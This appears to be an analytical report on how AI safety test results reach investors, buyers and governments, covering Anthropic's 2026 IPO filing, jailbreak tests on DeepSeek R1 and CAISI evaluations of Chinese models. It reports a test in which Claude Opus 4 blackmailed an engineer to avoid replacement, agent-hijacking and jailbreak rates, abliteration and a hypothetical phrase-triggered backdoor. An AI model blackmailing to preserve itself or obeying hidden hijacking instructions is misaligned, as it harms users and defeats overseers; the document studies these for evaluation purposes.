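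On 2 November, Anthropic amended the filing to add a warning about its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy that contains its capability thresholds (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). According to internal estimates, the company "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Three days later, METR published its own finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

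Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning using its models to build better ones, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do this. For an investor, a measurement of this ability that triggers extra precautions under the safety policy therefore also suggests that the plan is working. According to Mills, Anthropic acknowledged the conflict in the filing, saying that it needs the best models to succeed and that their abilities may advance faster than it can develop and validate safety measures.

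### Too much warning or too little

Reporters mostly treated the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing as extraordinarily alarming. Mills counted about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, and called the risks the wildest in IPO history. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic instead played down the danger "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, it did so because it wanted to claim a great mission and still sound like a normal company.

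IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes a passage in which Anthropic says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns about existential risk. Anthropic does not say there how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been much more specific elsewhere. Nolan reports that he has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and Mint reports his warning in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. An investor who read only that advanced AI "could pose" existential risks would not guess that Amodei's estimate was so high.

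The system cards are also more specific. In 2025, Anthropic reported a test in which Claude Opus 4 learned from fictional company emails that another model was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the replacement was said to share its values, Claude tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Reporters disagreed about how much of this reached investors. Mills wrote that Anthropic had included its own models among those that showed behaviour resembling blackmail, while IBTimes UK wrote that the company was describing future systems and not alleging that Claude behaves this way now. The card describes the scenario and gives the rate, which leaves less room for such confusion.

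Promises about slowing down also varied with the audience. In September, Amodei wrote that the industry must slow how fast it improves its models. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators by itself but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. On the day trading began, Amodei wrote "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety requires, and promised not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors who bought at $83 had committed their money by then. Rules limiting what a company can say during an offering may explain some of the delay, since Anthropic cited them when it declined to comment to the Los Angeles Times in October.

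Another explanation for the long list is that lawyers wrote it to protect the company, since shareholders find it harder to sue over a loss if the company warned them about its cause. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The second-longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, belonged to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, so a long section doesn't necessarily mean that a company fears for humanity.

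The State of AI, a news site, argues that the legal setting makes these warnings more credible than Anthropic's earlier ones. It says that talking about existential risk was for five years an easy way for Anthropic to stand out from its competitors, whereas a risk factor is a representation to investors for which the company can be liable. That is right about omissions, but a company is far more likely to be sued over a danger it left out than over one it mentioned needlessly. A careful lawyer would include the warning about catastrophe whether the company put the chance at one in a thousand or one in ten, so investors can learn little from it about the size of the danger.

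Mowshowitz and the lawyers' critics can both be right, because Anthropic listed more hazards than most companies would but described the most serious ones more mildly than its chief executive does. Its specific statements, such as the one that four models had entered real systems, are more informative than its general ones because they would be false if the events had not happened.

### Whether danger raises a company's value

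Critics often suggest that announcements like the one about Mythos raise the developer's valuation. This is plausible, because a model that can break into computers can probably do other valuable work, and investors who missed the system card will still see the headlines. The following table compares Anthropic's valuations with its quarterly revenue, which Rijo took from the amended filing. The first quarter's revenue is the half-year total minus the second quarter's.

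| Date in 2026 | Event | Valuation | Revenue in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Private funding round | $380 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview announced and withheld | None set | $11.6 billion |
| May | Private funding round | $965 billion | $11.6 billion |
| 18 November | Shares priced at $83 | About $1.5 trillion | $17.0 billion (third quarter) |
| 19 November | Trading opens at $111.50 | About $2 trillion | As above |

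Anthropic's valuation rose about 2.5-fold between February and May, a period that includes the Mythos announcement. Quarterly revenue rose about 2.4-fold from the first quarter to the second, so sales growth could explain nearly all of the increase. At the IPO price, the valuation was about 55% higher than in May, while revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third and was still rising in October.

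The announcement may still have brought in customers and raised revenue. Customers couldn't buy Mythos Preview unless Anthropic had selected them, but they may have bought Opus 4.6 because of the attention.

Economists usually measure an announcement's effect on a share price with an event study. They estimate how the share normally moves with the market, then look for an unusual move on the day of the news. Suppose a share normally rises 1.5% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 2% on the day of an announcement and the share rises 5%, the unexplained part is 2 percentage points. That could easily be chance if the share often strays 3 points from its expected movement on an ordinary day. Averaging 36 similar announcements would reduce the noise to about half a point, and an average effect of 2 points would then be convincing.

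Anthropic had no daily stock exchange price before 19 November 2026, so the method can't work properly for its April or June announcements. Prediction markets are a rough substitute. Mowshowitz used them to estimate that Anthropic's value fell by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue, which suggests that investors were watching sales closely.

Only timing links the safety claims Anthropic made during its share offering to the strong demand for its shares. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and said the models had undergone rigorous safety and alignment tests. It announced a price range of $70 to $78 the next day, and Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*, citing CNBC, reported that investors had already ordered all the shares on offer. The final price was above that range. But demand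 had been building for weeks, and a new product would have pleased investors with or without safety tests.

SpaceX is a partial counterexample. It owns xAI, whose early safety reporting was much thinner than Anthropic's, and its own risk section was 38 pages long. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that SpaceX was still worth about $1.77 trillion at its offer price in June. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so the comparison shows only that investors will pay a very high price without a long list of AI dangers.

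Publicizing a model's dangers also carries legal and financial risks. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Plaintiffs could quote a company's own warnings to show what it knew. Nolan adds that, according to the filing, the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A model's abilities might reasonably raise the price investors will pay while the resulting liability lowers it, and valuations show only the net effect.

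### Questionnaires, trust pages and certificates

Business customers usually examine a supplier before they sign a contract. A large company's security team sends a questionnaire asking, for example, who can read its data, how long the supplier keeps it, and whether the supplier trains models on it. AI suppliers now also get questions about jailbreaks and agent hijacking. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes a standard questionnaire for AI suppliers.

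Answering hundreds of customers' security questionnaires is expensive, so suppliers put their standard answers on a trust page, a public site that lists certificates and policies and lets customers request audit reports. Suppliers often attach a system card. The card then reaches customers' security teams, who are more likely than the press to look up the attack success rate for the kind of agent they plan to use.

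The certificate most relevant to AI is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. An outside auditor checks that the company has a working system for managing AI, including assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, keeping records and correcting problems. The auditor does not set a maximum jailbreak rate. Two suppliers could both hold the certificate even if attackers hijacked one's agent 5% of the time and the other's 60%, provided that both had assessed and managed the risk through a proper process. Customers can take "certified" on a trust page as evidence that the company is organised, but they will be misled if they take it as a score for the model.

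AIUC-1 is closer to a test of the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, introduced it in 2025 for AI agents and combines it with audits and insurance. Its requirements include regular attacks on the agent by outside testers. The insurance gives the company a reason to be strict that credit rating agencies lacked, because it would have to pay claims if it certified agents carelessly. However, it also earns money by certifying agents, and a lenient standard would attract more of them. The risk of losses will do most to keep it strict about common, moderate harms, such as an agent leaking customer records or promising refunds it shouldn't. Few insurers could pay for the catastrophes in Anthropic's filing, so a policy is little evidence that an agent won't cause one.

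### Security vendors and DeepSeek R1

Companies that sell protection for AI systems also publish tests, including a burst of tests on DeepSeek's R1. The Chinese company released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. A week later, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell about 17% in a day as investors worried that a cheap, capable model would reduce demand for chips.

On 31 January, Cisco, which sells networking and security equipment, reported that every one of 50 harmful prompts had succeeded against R1. Its researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, drew the prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that a model should refuse, and used an automated method to turn them into jailbreaks. Cisco put the cost of the test at less than $50. It gave the following rates for the other models:

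| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 96% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 86% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 26% |

Headlines focused on the 100% attack success rate against R1, but attacks on Llama failed only twice in 50 prompts, which is not a meaningful difference. A customer comparing R1 with GPT-4o would have learned that neither had a reliable defence against this technique. Attacks succeeded less often against o1-preview, OpenAI's reasoning model, and its gap with R1 was far too large to be chance.

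About two weeks earlier, on 15 January, Cisco had announced AI Defense, a product that protects companies' AI applications. Cisco stood to gain from showing that a popular model was unsafe without added protection, which is a reason to look for another test. CAISI later tested DeepSeek's models with different prompts and a different jailbreak, and also found them vulnerable.

Other vendors' results are hard to compare with Cisco's. Enkrypt AI, a start-up that sells AI security tools, reported that R1 was 11 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output. In Cisco's tests, R1 failed slightly less than four times as often as o1-preview, partly because o1-preview failed about a quarter of the time, which limits the ratio to about four. Qualys, another security company, reported a 58% failure rate in 885 attacks, but it had tested a much smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained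 on R1's answers. A buyer who saw Qualys's 58% and Cisco's 100% might have thought the two companies disagreed, when they had tested different models.

Sellers of the model could also describe their tests selectively. On 29 January, Microsoft added R1 to its cloud service and told customers that the model had gone through rigorous safety evaluations. This is compatible with Cisco's result, since Microsoft also supplies content filters and did not claim that R1 would resist every jailbreak. But customers learn almost nothing from being told that a model was tested if they can't see the results.

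### Testing for government buyers

A government can avoid much of this selective reporting by testing models itself before it buys them. CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration is meant to support such testing. If the same testers give every supplier's model the same tasks, no supplier can choose its best benchmark or leave out a bad one.

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer federal agencies their products for $1 for a year. When competing models cost almost nothing, an agency has more reason to choose on quality, security and terms of use, so test results could matter more. But testing support doesn't determine how much weight an agency gives to each of these, or what score would rule a model out. A supplier may also update its model after the purchase, so an agency needs to repeat the tests.

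Government agencies also ask for developers' own results. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies buying language models to request a model card or system card, among other documents. The guidance was mainly meant to enforce an order against ideological bias in AI, so safety documents became part of purchasing, but safety was not the main criterion.

The biggest federal decision about an AI supplier since then concerned limits on how its models could be used, not a safety score. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow all lawful uses of its models, which would have included domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with the company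 in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September.

Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. Refusing these uses therefore cost it sales, so the refusal is stronger evidence of its commitments than any statement in its launch posts. It is evidence of how Anthropic wants people to use its models, not of whether the models are safe.

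### Whether buyers act on the results

A customer choosing between models can use safety scores to estimate how much the safer one would save. Suppose a company's agent reads 100,000 outside emails a year, and one in 10,000 contains an attempt to hijack it. In the test Anthropic advertised for Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 12.6% of the time against GPT-5.1. At those rates, the ten hostile emails would lead to about 0.5 successful attacks a year with Opus 4.5 and 1.3 with GPT-5.1. If each successful attack costs $50,000, Opus 4.5 would save the company about $40,000 a year.

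A company spending $1 million a year on the model would save more from a 5% discount than from choosing the safer model. But if a successful attack exposed medical records and cost $5 million, the safer model would save about $4 million a year, and the hijacking rate would matter more than the price. The test's attacks were probably stronger than ordinary ones, so both estimates are probably too high, though the comparison between the models may still hold. Buyers with sensitive data should therefore care much more about these results than buyers who use a model to draft advertisements.

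Anthropic told investors that many of its customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time, the Los Angeles Times reports. Its revenue still rose by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, even though it had disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Growth was much slower than in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to disappointment with several Claude models, strong competition from GPT-6 Astra, Fable's data-retention terms and possibly the season.

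His explanation fits how most companies buy software, though he is giving it as a commentator and doesn't base it on a survey of customers. Total revenue can also hide cautious buyers. If a hospital turned Claude down because of the break-ins while two software companies doubled their spending, the revenue figures wouldn't show the lost sale.

Governments reacted to DeepSeek more visibly. Australia banned its products from government devices on 4 February 2025, four days after Cisco published its test, and several other governments restricted the app around the same time. Their stated reasons were mostly security and data going to China, and the jailbreak results played little part. Running R1's downloaded weights on a private server can keep data from DeepSeek, but the model remains just as easy to jailbreak.

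## How the United States government tests Chinese models

CAISI, the American government's testing body, examined Chinese models more systematically than Cisco and the other security vendors had, and it has no product to sell. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it published at least five assessments that compared Chinese and American models on the same tests. But the government has told CAISI to help the American AI industry, which gives it an interest in how the comparisons turn out.

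### CAISI's mandate

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. A month later the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish its evaluations. According to NIST, CAISI must also track the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition, and look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems.

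According to NIST, the plan also tells CAISI to collaborate with leading American developers. NIST calls the centre a key part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI. It says the centre, now named CAISSI, is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission also had two such jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Congress separated them in 1974 after years of complaints that promotion came first. The conflict is milder at CAISI because it can't license or ban a model. Its influence comes from what it measures and publishes, so any bias would most likely appear in its choice of tests, comparisons and headlines.

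The Action Plan tells CAISI to publish its evaluations of Chinese models, but nothing in CAISI's published list of tasks requires it to release its tests of American models, which it runs under voluntary agreements with their developers. In late 2024, under its earlier name, the institute published joint pre-release tests with UK AISI of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since then, American models have mostly appeared in its public reports for comparison with Chinese ones.

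### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

For its first report, released on 30 September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and other federal agencies.

That November it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on many of the same benchmarks. CAISI published the new scores beside the old ones, which makes the two evaluations easy to compare:

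| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 65.6% | 66.7% | 42.2% | 36.7% | 50.5% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5% | 46.9% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 63.0% | 66.7% | 42.6% | 54.8% | 56.2% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 86.9% | 78.8% | 71.2% | 79.3% | 83.8% |
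| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8% | 82.2% | 82.3% | 86.2% | 93.1% |

In its summary of the September report, NIST compared the best DeepSeek model with the best American one and found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. The size of those gaps depends on which American model is used for comparison. DeepSeek V3.1 trailed GPT-5 by more than 33 points on Cybench but Opus 4 by only 7, and it beat Opus 4 in mathematics. The comparison with the best model is useful to a buyer who can choose any American model, but the whole table is more informative about whether Chinese companies are behind American companies in general.

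CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. That fits most of the scores, though the 14-point rise on CVE-Bench is hard to call modest. Kimi also scored higher than gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on four of the five tests in the table, and CAISI acknowledged that Kimi had advanced the open-weight frontier.

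The security results in the September report attracted more attention. Agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were hijacked 12 times as often as those using American models. Under a jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login credentials.

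A ratio such as "12 times" could describe rates of 60% and 5%, or of 1.2% and 0.1%, and the practical difference would be far smaller in the second case. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives an underlying rate for a different DeepSeek model, V3.1. Attackers got V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of attempts and never succeeded against the leading American model. At that rate, a company couldn't safely let an agent built on it read outside email without further protection.

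CAISI also reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach similar performance on 13 benchmarks. The news release did not name the model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini. The finding surprised people because DeepSeek was known for low prices. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explained that the price of a token is only part of the cost of an answer, because a model may need more steps and retries to finish the job. For example, a model that charges $1 per million tokens and uses 90,000 tokens to solve a problem costs 9 cents per problem, while one that charges $2 and uses 30,000 costs 6 cents.

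For its last set of tests, CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, an Israeli security news site. It then counted how often the answers repeated misleading claims made by the Chinese Communist Party. TechRepublic reports that V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI added questions before testing Kimi K2 Thinking, so the Kimi scores are not comparable with these. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

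### How CAISI combines results into one score

By May 2026, when it published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI was combining each model's results into a single score, using an approach inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Average marks are a poor way to compare students who sat different exams, because one exam may have been harder. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every student together. A student who solves problems that most others got wrong is rated as more able, and a problem that only able students solve is rated as more difficult.

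CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version of the theory, in which the probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. If the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, θ − δ is 0 and the model succeeds half the time. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit all the successes and failures. In V4 Pro's evaluation, these came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

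It then converts θ to a scale like chess's Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance is odds of 3.) One unit of θ is about 174 points on this scale.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference equals 2.65 units of θ, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task (e²·⁶⁵ ≈ 14). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61% of the time, and on an easier one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 99% of the time.

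The gap looks much smaller on individual benchmarks. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating software, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, which is about 4.5 times the odds. Part of the reason is that benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. If V4 Pro solved a third of the tasks 99% of the time, a third 50% of the time and a third 1% of the time, its overall score would be 50%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve them about 99.9%, 93% and 12% of the time, for an overall score of 69%, which is only 2.2 times the odds. Having 14 times the odds therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 gets 14 times as much work done.

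The method also lets CAISI estimate results that it didn't collect. It ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond. After estimating the model's ability from the tasks it did run, it could calculate the probability of success on each remaining challenge and add up the probabilities. V4 Pro's published score of 32% on that test comes from this kind of calculation.

A single score can't show where the lower-scoring model is better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, about 200 points above V4 Pro, but V4 Pro beat it on all three mathematics tests. V4 Pro lost by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

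The overall score therefore depends on how much each subject counts. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight and divided each subject's weight equally among its benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test in V4 Pro's evaluation, so it had a large influence on the score, while the three mathematics tests shared one subject's weight. Equal weighting is reasonable, but a buyer who wants a model for mathematics would weight the subjects differently.

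### How a score becomes "8 months"

CAISI's best-known conclusion about V4 Pro is that it lagged the frontier by about 8 months. V4 Pro roughly matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier.

CAISI also plotted the best models' scores against their release dates and fitted a straight line for each country. In the GLM-5.2 report, it counts a model as frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model from the same country. The capability lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, or how long ago the American line reached the Chinese line's current score.

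If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose by 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 57 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's margin of 28 points either way on V4 Pro's score changes the estimated lag by only about half a month. The choice of tests affects the estimate far more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked level with models about two months old, and DeepSeek put its own lag at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

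American progress has also been uneven. By the same measure, the frontier gained about 200 points in the six months to Opus 4.6, in February 2026, and about 260 in the next two months. A model scoring 800 would have been behind the best American model by a factor of three in odds in February, and by a factor of 14 at the end of April, only two months later. The number of months is easier to remember than the odds, but it is a less useful guide to how the two models would perform on the same job.

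### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In July 2026, CAISI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was similar to GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. CAISI did not state how many months GLM-5.2 lagged behind American models, but GPT-5.2 came out six months before it and Opus 4.6 four months before it.

The fall in the measured lag from eight months to six may not mean that Chinese developers were catching up. CAISI's table of results for GLM-5.2 has no abstract reasoning test, one of the subjects in which V4 Pro had trailed Opus 4.6 badly. Removing a subject in which Chinese models are weak would shorten the measured lag even if the models had not improved. To measure the trend properly, CAISI would have to score V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on the same tests, which it could do by leaving ARC-AGI-2 out of both scores.

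GLM-5.2's best result was in agent security, where none of the public attacks CAISI tried hijacked it. CAISI gave the model a simulated workspace with emails, calendar events and documents, and hid instructions for four malicious tasks in them. For each combination of task and hiding place, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on practice cases, then ran the real test with the one that had worked best against the model, as a competent attacker would.

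CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood them for longer than its open-weight rivals. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so it is narrower evidence than the rest. CAISI concluded only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models, which seems right. The finding doesn't extend to the other Chinese models, which did worse on the same tests.

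Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, before making the weights available for download. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model was significantly worse at hacking than the most capable American models but better than GLM-5.2. The two institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

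| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | Not given as one figure |
| ExploitBench, tasks ending in full control of the program | 0 of 41 | Not given as one figure | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in 1 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be between about 2% and 40%. In April, only Claude Mythos Preview had finished the simulation, and Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps. Kimi K3 averaged 17, which puts it about level with Opus 4.6, an American model released five months earlier, provided that UK AISI had not changed the set-up since April.

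The steps also get harder. According to TechInformed, they run from reconnaissance and stolen passwords to an attack on the company's software supply chain, and the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialised knowledge. A model that reaches step 17 has therefore done less than half of the work.

UK AISI and CAISI labelled their results preliminary and warned that Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was wider than for other models. They also gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, up from the 21.4% (standard error 0.9) that CAISI had reported two weeks earlier, and the later assessment does not explain the change. Kimi K3's 8-point lead would remain after a shift of that size.

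Kimi K3 may have been the last Chinese model the centre reported on in 2026, since NIST's mid-November list of AI news included no later evaluation of one. However, the list also omitted the GLM-5.2 assessment, and members of Congress had been asking since August why reports on particular models had disappeared.

### Tests that outsiders can't repeat

Several of CAISI's tests are private, including PortBench, the hijacking test and the sets of malicious requests. These tests contribute a good deal to the conclusion that Chinese models lag, but outsiders cannot check whether the questions are fair. If CAISI published the tests, developers could train on the answers. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a private chemistry test with CAISI, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. This can happen without the developer intending it, because the huge collections of text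 used to train models may include the questions.

CAISI has made some checks on its testing possible. It committed to its test suite for V4 Pro in advance. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, and Z.ai's on that test and a mathematics test, which shows that it was running the models properly. For GLM-5.2, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, which a tester trying to make a Chinese model look bad would not have done. Without that prompt, the scores would have been 5% to 10% lower.

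Committing to a suite in advance doesn't prevent someone from choosing subjects in which American models are known to be strong, and reproducing a score on a public test doesn't show whether the private tests are good. CAISI runs downloaded Chinese models itself, but it tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on someone else's servers, which requires revealing its private questions. If an American company kept those questions, it could train a later model on them, though CAISI's agreements may forbid this.

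The best remedy would be for another public body to run the private tests under a confidentiality agreement and publish its own scores. The joint work on Kimi K3 is a step in that direction, because UK AISI designed The Last Ones and has no duty to promote American companies. CAISI has also promised a full description of PortBench.

### One American model in the cost comparison

The 2025 finding that DeepSeek costs more is based on a comparison with GPT-5-mini alone, although NIST's heading referred to "comparable U.S. models." That comparison proves that a buyer had a better deal available, but not that American models in general were cheaper, since the report's other American models could have been much more expensive.

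For V4 Pro, CAISI explained its choice of comparison model more fully. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini's overall score was 749, close to V4 Pro's 800. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

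CAISI calculated these costs only on tasks that both models solved. This prevents a model from looking cheap because it gave up early. But it leaves out the money spent on failed attempts and gives a model no credit for solving tasks that its rival couldn't. A business that pays for every attempt would want to count both.

Which model is cheaper also depends on the task. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million of output for V4 Pro, while OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. If both models used the same number of tokens, a task with 100,000 tokens of new documents and a 2,000-token answer would cost about 18 cents with V4 Pro and 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. A short question with 20,000 tokens of reasoning would cost about 7 cents with V4 Pro and 9 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

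CAISI listed V4 Pro's lower cost among its key findings, which is evidence that its mandate did not stop it from reporting bad news for American companies. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving the adoption of Chinese models, and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price buyers wanted.

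### Downloaded models against finished products

When CAISI measured ability in 2026, it switched off the filters that American companies add to their models. It switched them on to measure jailbreaks and hijacking, because customers get the models with filters. It added no filters to the Chinese models in either case, so its comparison of safeguards is between American models with filters and Chinese models without them.

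CAISI's reason is that a company running a downloaded model on its own computers would get it in that form. The comparison is right for such a company, but much less useful to someone who wants to know whether Z.ai trains its models to refuse as well as OpenAI does, because the filters may account for much of the difference. CAISI also warned that tests of the Chinese companies' own online services could produce different results, especially on security and safeguards.

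A fairer test of training would compare Chinese open-weight models with an American one run in the same way. CAISI could have done this in 2025, since the American models it tested included gpt-oss, but its news release gave only a combined figure of 8% for the American models. Separate rates for gpt-oss and the closed models would have shown how much of the American advantage came from filters.

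How much this objection matters depends on who is at risk. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. With an open-weight model, the attacker doesn't need a clever prompt, because they can alter the weights so that the model stops refusing, which researchers call abliteration. CAISI therefore treats its jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model. A buyer is at little risk if criminals can jailbreak a copy they downloaded themselves.

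In agent hijacking, the user is the victim. A company that runs an agent on its own copy of a Chinese model wants the model to resist hijacking, and nobody else will supply that protection. CAISI's hijacking comparison is most useful to these companies, and it is also the one in which GLM-5.2 did well.

### Politics and hidden behaviour

In the 2025 news release, NIST listed censorship beside security flaws as a possible risk to developers, consumers and national security. A programmer whose agent hands over a password and a student who gets a misleading answer about Chinese history face different risks, and a model can have either defect without the other. Combining the two makes the overall verdict sound worse without telling either person much about their own risk.

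CAISI has a good reason to measure censorship, since its mandate covers foreign influence, and it published separate figures. A more serious limitation is that it tests only for one government's claims. American models repeated the Chinese party's claims in 2% to 3% of answers, but the tests don't measure how often any model repeats misleading claims from Washington. The results support the conclusion that Chinese models lean towards Beijing, especially in Chinese, but they can't show that American models are neutral.

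NIST was similarly confusing about popularity. It listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged American models, and in the same release it warned that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Low adoption is a commercial weakness and high adoption makes any security flaw more important, but adoption is not a property of the model that a safety test can measure.

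In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford argued that NIST had turned open science into a security scare. Hartford makes open models, so he has an interest in their reputation. He points out that NIST's report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data in DeepSeek's models. CAISI had shown that outsiders could trick the models into doing harm, which is a reason for caution whether or not DeepSeek intended it. But readers who took the report as proof that DeepSeek had sabotaged its own models were wrong.

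The tests also can't rule out sabotage. A developer could train a model to write secure code except when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and the model would pass every benchmark that didn't include the phrase. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that the security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. CAISI's mandate includes looking for backdoors, but none of its four assessments after the first DeepSeek report includes a test for them.

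## How government test results enter arguments about an AI race

Officials, members of Congress, think tanks and newspapers cite the gap between Chinese and American models to argue for export controls, sanctions, lighter regulation and, occasionally, a slowdown. Many of them rely on a race narrative, in which AI development is a contest between countries that one side must win. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race".

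### From test report to slogan

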